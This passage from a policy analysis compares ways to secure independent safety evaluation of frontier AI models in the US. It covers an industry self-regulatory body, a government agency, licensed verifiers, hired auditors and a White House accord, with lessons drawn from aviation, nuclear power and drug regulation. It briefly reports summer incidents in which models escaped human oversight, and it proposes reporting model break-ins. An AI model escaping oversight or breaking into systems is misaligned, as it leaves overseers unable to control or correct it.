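Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall at tracks under the Authority. If horses made 200,000 starts a year at those tracks, about 246 died in 2023 and 180 in 2024. Two such years would typically differ by about 20 deaths by chance, but these differed by 66. Far fewer horses race at the other tracks, so the increase there could easily be due to chance.

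The difference between the two groups can't all be attributed to the Authority. Deaths had already fallen from 2.00 per 1,000 starts in 2009 to 1.39 in 2021, before it had any power, as tracks and state regulators improved their own rules. The tracks outside it also tend to offer less prize money and may attract less healthy horses. The figures exclude deaths in training. Still, after the Authority's rules took effect, deaths fell only at the tracks they covered, which is better evidence for compulsory oversight than any from the other four industries.

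Safety is much easier to measure in horse racing than in AI. Tracks hold thousands of races a year under similar conditions, and horse deaths are unambiguous, so the Authority can see within a year or two whether a rule is working.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' employees approve technical work on its behalf. In its January 2011 report, the oil spill commission praised this as a good way for government and industry to share experts. Major airline accidents fell by about three quarters between the 1950s and 1991, although airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights.

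The FAA had recently given Boeing more control over the engineers who acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint them individually, but from 2009 Boeing could select them, and they reported to Boeing managers. The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing as a project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for certifying the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

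The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but didn't give the FAA an updated safety assessment. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers acting for the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency.

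A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a sensor gave false readings, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing engineers who replied said they perceived undue pressure in their work for the FAA.

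Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each of these engineers and assign them an adviser from its own staff. Managers who interfere with them face fines, and manufacturers must disclose details of systems like MCAS. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate by influencing the engineers' pay and who would be laid off first.

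The case shows how delegation can fail. Engineers found a serious problem, but they worked for the company that would lose money if they reported it, and the regulator had come to depend on them for information. One aircraft is not enough to show that delegation makes flying more dangerous, since safety had improved over a long period while the practice was in use.

AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models, except that no agency has to approve the result. Testers employed by an SRO would face less pressure, but Thomas also wants the SRO to borrow staff from developers, and those staff would have the same divided loyalty. An SRO could let them advise on how tests work but keep them out of decisions about their employer's models.

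### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The voluntary arrangements worked only when ignoring them had consequences. INPO had no legal power, but its members could lose their insurance or face the NRC. Responsible Care had neither threat behind it at first. King, writing for Tuck School of Business, similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

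By this measure, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning is more like early Responsible Care than INPO. A developer doesn't need a licence or any particular insurance to release a model, so it could ignore a bad rating. Businesses might refuse to buy from it, but only if they saw the rating and could easily switch to another model.

A regulator that backs up an industry body also has to be willing to act. The NRC closed Peach Bottom, but the FAA left the 737 MAX in service after the first crash. The government has improvised its response to AI, as when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. An agency with legal authority to block models and published criteria for doing so would put more consistent pressure on developers.

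Frontier AI partly meets the condition of shared exposure, where one company's accident hurts the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Federal law makes this shared exposure explicit in nuclear power. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of every reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor.

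AI developers have no such common fund, and a rival's accident might bring them new customers. But they could all suffer if a disaster led Congress to restrict every advanced model. Thomas reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, so that reaction is plausible. When officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI also had to delay the public release of its next model.

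Competition is the biggest difference between AI developers and nuclear operators. When INPO began, most operators were utilities with regional monopolies and prices set by the state, so they lost nothing by showing a neighbouring utility how to run a plant better. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies would be as open, because an inspector might see technology that a rival could copy. The problem would be worse in AI, because the training methods an inspector most needs to understand are also what developers most want to keep from one another.

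Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and Hausman (2014) found that nuclear plants were no less safe afterwards. This suggests that competition alone doesn't ruin safety. But those plants still sold identical electricity and gained from avoiding shutdowns, and both INPO and the NRC still monitored them.

An AI SRO could therefore copy INPO's thorough inspections but not its use of rivals as inspectors. It would need its own permanent staff, who would be barred from joining a competing developer for a time after leaving. Private meetings where chief executives compare grades might also work less well. Among the 26 utilities, a poor grade was embarrassing and other companies offered to help, but with only five AI developers, a rival might leak the grade to win customers.

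It would also be hard to tell whether an AI SRO was working. Researchers could test Responsible Care because the government already collected emissions data from both members and non-members, and the racing industry had counted horse deaths for more than a decade before the Authority existed. AI has no comparable record of harm. Congress could start one by requiring developers to report serious incidents, including break-ins by their models and dangerous faults found after release, beginning a year or two before the SRO's rules took effect. With so few developers, a before-and-after comparison would still be rough, and reported incidents might rise at first under stricter oversight simply because developers were looking harder.

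## Other ways to secure independent evaluation, and where US law stands

Congress could make developers accept independent testing without creating an AI SRO. It could have a government agency test the models, have developers choose among government-licensed private verifiers, or require each developer to hire an outside auditor. Bills and state laws in 2026 used elements of all three designs, and the largest developers also made voluntary promises.

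### A government agency that tests models

Amodei would regulate AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An aircraft maker can't sell a new design until it has shown the agency that the design meets federal standards. An AI developer would submit its model to government staff for testing and couldn't put it on the market until their agency approved it.

If an agency has the power to approve models, the developer has to show that its model is safe, whereas if the agency has only emergency powers, the government has to show that the model is dangerous. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were. An agency with approval power could hold back a model like that until the developer explained the results, but one with only emergency powers would probably have to let it go on sale.

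Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, puts the burden of stopping a dangerous model on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

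A cyberattack that threatened $900 million of damage but no lives would fall below that threshold. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that the leading developers have recently disclosed caused harm on the scale the bill describes. The bill would protect developers from improvised orders like the export controls of June 2026, but it falls well short of the aviation system Amodei described.

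OpenAI's blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, but would not give it the power to block models. CAISI would test each model together with its safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. A new version would need another evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold.

Publishing CAISI's advice would put some pressure on a developer that ignored it, since customers would see the advice and injured people could cite it in court. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using and buying frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. That would matter to a company with large government contracts, but much less to one that sells mostly to consumers.

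Between releases, private assessors certified by CAISI would check developers periodically. OpenAI wants them to start with recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and with the models that companies use internally. This would cover models that Hassabis's proposed test leaves out. Few organisations can do this work yet, so CAISI would give grants to new ones.

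In September 2026 the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government stop the release of certain unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models. That month the Senate also blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

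### Private verifiers with a government licence

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a system they called regulatory markets. They wanted to combine the government's authority with the skills and speed of private companies. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
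2. It licenses private verifiers that can show they are able to achieve that result.
3. Each developer must hire a licensed verifier but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the verifiers' work and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

Verifiers would compete by finding better or cheaper ways to measure risk. A small developer might choose a verifier that specialises in open-weight models. An AI SRO has no competitor, so if its tests are slow or badly designed, its members have to put up with them until the board or the supervisor acts.

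The hardest part for the government would be checking the verifiers. If verifiers oversaw self-driving cars, officials could count accidents and see within a year or two which verifiers' clients crashed more often. Frontier AI may cause no catastrophe for years and then cause one, and until then a careless verifier's record could look as good as a careful one's. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the tests, using its own experts.

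Developers would also be tempted to shop around for a lenient verifier. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer and would lose the contract if it failed the developer's next model. Its licence is worth $100 million, and the government withdraws the licence if it catches the verifier passing a dangerous model. If the government re-checks one certificate in ten, passing a dangerous model has an expected cost of $10 million, which is less than the $20 million a year the verifier would lose by failing it. To make passing the model the more expensive choice, the government would have to re-check more than one certificate in five, or more than two in five if re-checks caught only half of the bad certificates.

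The small number of developers makes this worse. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can easily survive losing one, but a verifier of frontier models might have only two, and losing either could put it out of business. Assigning verifiers to developers at random would remove the temptation, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat, but it would also remove most of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted.

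California has tried to put parts of this idea into law. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This protection would have given developers a reason to join a voluntary system, but the stronger the protection, the more a developer gains by finding a lenient certifier. OpenAI itself argues against blanket protection from liability.

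Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that laws California enacted in the autumn create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation should keep out people who can't do the work, but it does little to stop competent auditors from going easy on clients to keep their business, unless the state also checks the quality of individual audits.

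### Auditors that developers hire

The simplest approach is to make each developer hire an outside auditor, as public companies do for their accounts. An Illinois law, SB 315, already requires safety audits. OpenAI wants a federal version that would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check their safety frameworks, internal controls and governance.

In Congress, this approach has advanced furthest in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Thomas uses for SRO membership.

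The FRONTIER Act would give the government a role alongside auditors. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order if a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its release. This power covers more of a company's activity than the compulsory test Hassabis proposes, but it applies only in an emergency.

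Anthropic's draft bill relies on outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This improves on a confidential audit because the evaluator could not legally keep such a finding secret. But the duty applies only to dangers the evaluator has found, so a developer could still prefer an evaluator who searches less thoroughly.

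*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. At the same panel discussion, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that legislators must first define what an audit would measure. He suggested building on the work of established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Without an agreed standard, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, and the developer could hire the one whose approach it preferred.

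Congress could fix some of these problems without an SRO. It could let Commerce choose the auditor from its register, have developers pay into a common fund, and require a second team to repeat part of each audit. The same changes made auditors in Gujarat report more honestly. They would provide much of the benefit of an AI SRO without giving industry governors a vote on the rules.

### Voluntary promises

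In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could notice an undeclared training run or a rushed test that an annual auditor would miss. They would also have the deep access that METR thinks evaluators need to find a model's hidden faults. But the developer lets them in voluntarily and can make them leave.

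The White House accord of 29 September is one page long and sets out four layers of control. Crowell & Moring lists these as internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

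The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any faults the auditor finds. Its members would have no management job at the developer, but as directors they would still owe duties to its shareholders, who gain from an early release. Such a committee can stop managers from suppressing a report, but it is less likely to delay an important model because of a danger to people outside the company.

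The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI development. Lawyers had predicted this danger for joint safety work, and a voluntary accord gives the companies none of the protection from antitrust liability that close government supervision might.

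Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the framework for the government's own voluntary review by 1 August, as Trump's June order required, but wouldn't say whether they would publish it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, argues that Congress needs to see the whole framework while it writes its own rules. The request is reasonable, because officials could publish the procedure and the general criteria without revealing the test questions.

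### How the designs compare

The table uses Thomas's design for the AI SRO because it is the most detailed. The entries for licensed verifiers describe Clark and Hadfield's proposal, and those for hired auditors describe the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft.

| | AI SRO | Government agency | Licensed verifiers | Hired auditors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The SRO | The agency | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer |
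| Who pays? | Compute providers, through a levy | Taxpayers or developers, through fees | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who sets the standard? | The SRO drafts it and the supervisor approves it | The agency, within limits set by Congress | The government sets the goal and verifiers choose the method | Congress in outline, with much of the detail in the developer's own framework | The signatories |
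| Who can stop a release? | Mainly the supervisor | The agency in Amodei's version, nobody in OpenAI's | The government, if the law makes a certificate compulsory | Commerce by emergency order, or a judge at its request | The developer |
| How fast can rules change? | Tests in days under an approved method, full rules in months | Formal rules often take over a year, but guidance is quicker | Methods in weeks, goals as slowly as any government rule | Frameworks quickly, the law only through Congress | As soon as the companies agree |
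| Who answers to the public? | The supervisor | The agency's head | The licensing agency | Commerce | Nobody directly |

A government agency is the easiest option to hold to account. Voters elect the president who appoints its head, Congress can question its staff, and open-records law covers its documents. It also avoids the need for a board of competitors and disputes over which governors are independent. If developers have to wait for an agency's approval, they can't get a dangerous model through by finding a more lenient tester.

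The argument for licensed verifiers is strongest while nobody knows how to test these models well. An agency or an SRO would probably settle on one method, and any flaws in that method would affect the evaluation of every model. Several verifiers would make different mistakes, and if one found a danger the others missed, the government could require all of them to test for it. That benefit depends on verifiers sharing their findings, which competitors won't do unless the law requires it.

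Hired auditors could begin work soon because Congress wouldn't have to create an agency or approve a rulebook, and auditors could start with the safety frameworks that developers already publish. The FRONTIER Act shows that members of both parties can support the idea. The weakness of hiring auditors is that the developer still picks who judges its work.

An AI SRO takes that choice away from the developer and could pay its testers far more than an agency could. In exchange, the public has to accept that companies help write the rules they follow.

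Civil-society groups reject that exchange. In a letter of 16 September, published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory, independent evaluations and for states to keep the right to go beyond federal law. The groups cited the summer's incidents, in which models escaped human oversight, and argued that developers weren't fully open about them.

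Thomas's version of an SRO would satisfy part of that demand, because the supervisor would have the final say over every rule. But the supervisor would usually be reacting to a draft by people with industry connections, and would have fewer experts than the SRO to find what the draft left out. The groups' objection therefore has force even against an SRO that meets every constitutional requirement.

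### Whether an agency could match an SRO

Thomas replies that Congress rarely gives an agency the pay, funding and speed of an SRO. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both funded largely by industry fees, show how far this is true.

#### Money

Drug companies' fees pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on prescription drugs. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, through hourly charges for reviews and an annual fee of over $5 million for each operating reactor. An AI agency could also charge fees. If it needed $400 million a year and tested 20 models in that time, an average fee of $20 million per model would cover its budget. An annual charge on each developer would provide a steadier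 income, because it wouldn't fall when companies released fewer models.

Congress has therefore shown that it will make an industry pay for its regulator, but it has been much less willing to give up control of the money. The NRC can spend only what Congress appropriates, however much it collects in fees. The FDA also needs Congress's permission to collect and spend its fees, and Congress has to renew the drug fee programme every five years. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the FDA used fees left over from earlier years to keep reviewing drugs, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee.

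During a shutdown like that, an AI agency would have to stop testing, and developers would have to either wait for weeks or release their models untested. An SRO could keep testing on its own funds, but a supervisor that depended on Congress would still have to send staff home. The SEC furloughed about nine tenths of its staff in the same shutdown. Congress could protect either system by making the levy or fees available without an annual vote, as it already does for the agency that supervises national banks.

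#### Pay

In 2016 Congress let the FDA pay some scientists and other specialists more than the normal civil-service scale allows, up to the president's salary of $400,000. This is a significant exception to Thomas's rule, but the maximum is still far below the $1 million he gives for a good AI engineer. An agency that hired 200 specialists at the FDA's maximum would spend $80 million a year on them, compared with $200 million at an SRO, but the saving would not help much if the best 50 candidates all turned down the job.

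Some people would accept less money for work they thought important, as staff at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute do. They might do it for two or three years, which is why OpenAI suggests temporary tours of duty in government. An agency could also hire contractors at market rates for the most difficult tests. But Thomas is largely right about pay, because no federal regulator that depends on scientists pays close to what frontier developers offer.

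#### Speed

Congress has set a general standard that drugs must be safe and effective, and the FDA decides case by case whether the evidence meets it, without writing a new rule for each new kind of drug. The agency also publishes guidance on the evidence it expects, and can revise that guidance without the full rulemaking procedure. An AI agency with a general standard could change its tests in the same way, so it wouldn't necessarily be slower than an SRO that needs its supervisor to approve its rules.

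Decisions can still take a long time. The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them, and on urgent ones within six. The NRC took about six years to certify NuScale's small reactor, which was a new type of design. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Neither agency's timetable would suit a product that may be out of date within a year, but drug trials and reactor designs involve much more paperwork than a software test, and CAISI has already tested models in weeks.

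Deadlines can also encourage hasty approvals. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems that led companies to withdraw them or add serious warnings. FDA officials challenged some of the data, but the researchers maintained that the pattern held after they made corrections. An AI SRO with 30 days to test a model would face the same temptation to rush.

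#### Influence from the industry and the president

Paying fees to a government agency also gives an industry some influence over it. Every five years, the FDA negotiates its targets with drug-company associations before Congress renews the fees. This gives companies a large say in how quickly the FDA works, although they don't vote on individual drugs and the FDA must also consult patients' groups. An AI agency would need similar talks with a handful of developers, even with no industry governors on its board.

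Industry money doesn't protect an agency from the president either. In 2025 the health department said it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but would spare drug reviewers. That June, Trump dismissed a member of the NRC. He couldn't dismiss an SRO's governors, but he could have the supervisor overrule them.

Thomas's answer is therefore convincing on pay and partly convincing on independence. It is much weaker on funding, because Congress has for decades made other industries pay for their regulators. It is also much weaker on speed, which depends more on how the law is written than on who employs the testers. An agency with the FDA's fees, pay limits and general standard would be a serious alternative to an AI SRO. Congress might not agree to create such an agency, but a compulsory SRO would also need a new statute.

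### The position in December 2026

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

Those majorities aren't enough to pass a law without Republicans. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

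| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Independent auditors | Lori Trahan is rewriting it, without her Republican co-author's agreement so far |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft (Senate) | In dispute when the talks became public | No text in September, and the Republicans are about to lose control of the Senate |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Private draft |
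| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | A process led by NIST | Part of a framework he published in July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new federal agency, with a pause on advanced development until it exists | Introduced in both houses in September |

None of the frontier-model bills in Crowell & Moring's November survey would create an SRO. One bill in the survey, from Ted Lieu, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and is about to enter Congress, wants safety standards with independent verification and fines for companies that break them. These proposals would give a government department or an outside auditor the role that Thomas would give an SRO.

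The FRONTIER Act is probably the bill to watch, because it already had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The biggest dispute over the bill concerns state laws. The original text would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, hadn't agreed to the changes.

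If Congress overrode state laws, a developer would have to pass only one set of audits, but a weak federal audit would replace stronger ones, such as those Illinois might demand. If stricter state laws survived, a developer could face several audits of the same model. OpenAI recommends common standards that let one audit count in several states, which would reduce the duplication without lowering the requirements.

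At the event Keith reported on, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler didn't expect the president to sign one in that time. States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill on safety protocols and incident reports.

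The administration has meanwhile left the accord to its Super Intelligence Force. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The force also asked the president's scientific advisers for a report on AI's risks to computer security and infrastructure, its biological risks, and the control of models. If the force's 120 days began on 15 October, its own recommendations are due around 12 February 2027.

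On 3 December members of the force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors could start work a month before the standards exist, and the committees may have almost nothing to review at their first meeting.

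These dates make the accord more concrete than it was in September, but each company still chooses its auditor and writes its own standards, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The force could still recommend an SRO in February, but it would then have to persuade a Congress whose new majority has so far sponsored bills that rely on agencies and auditors.
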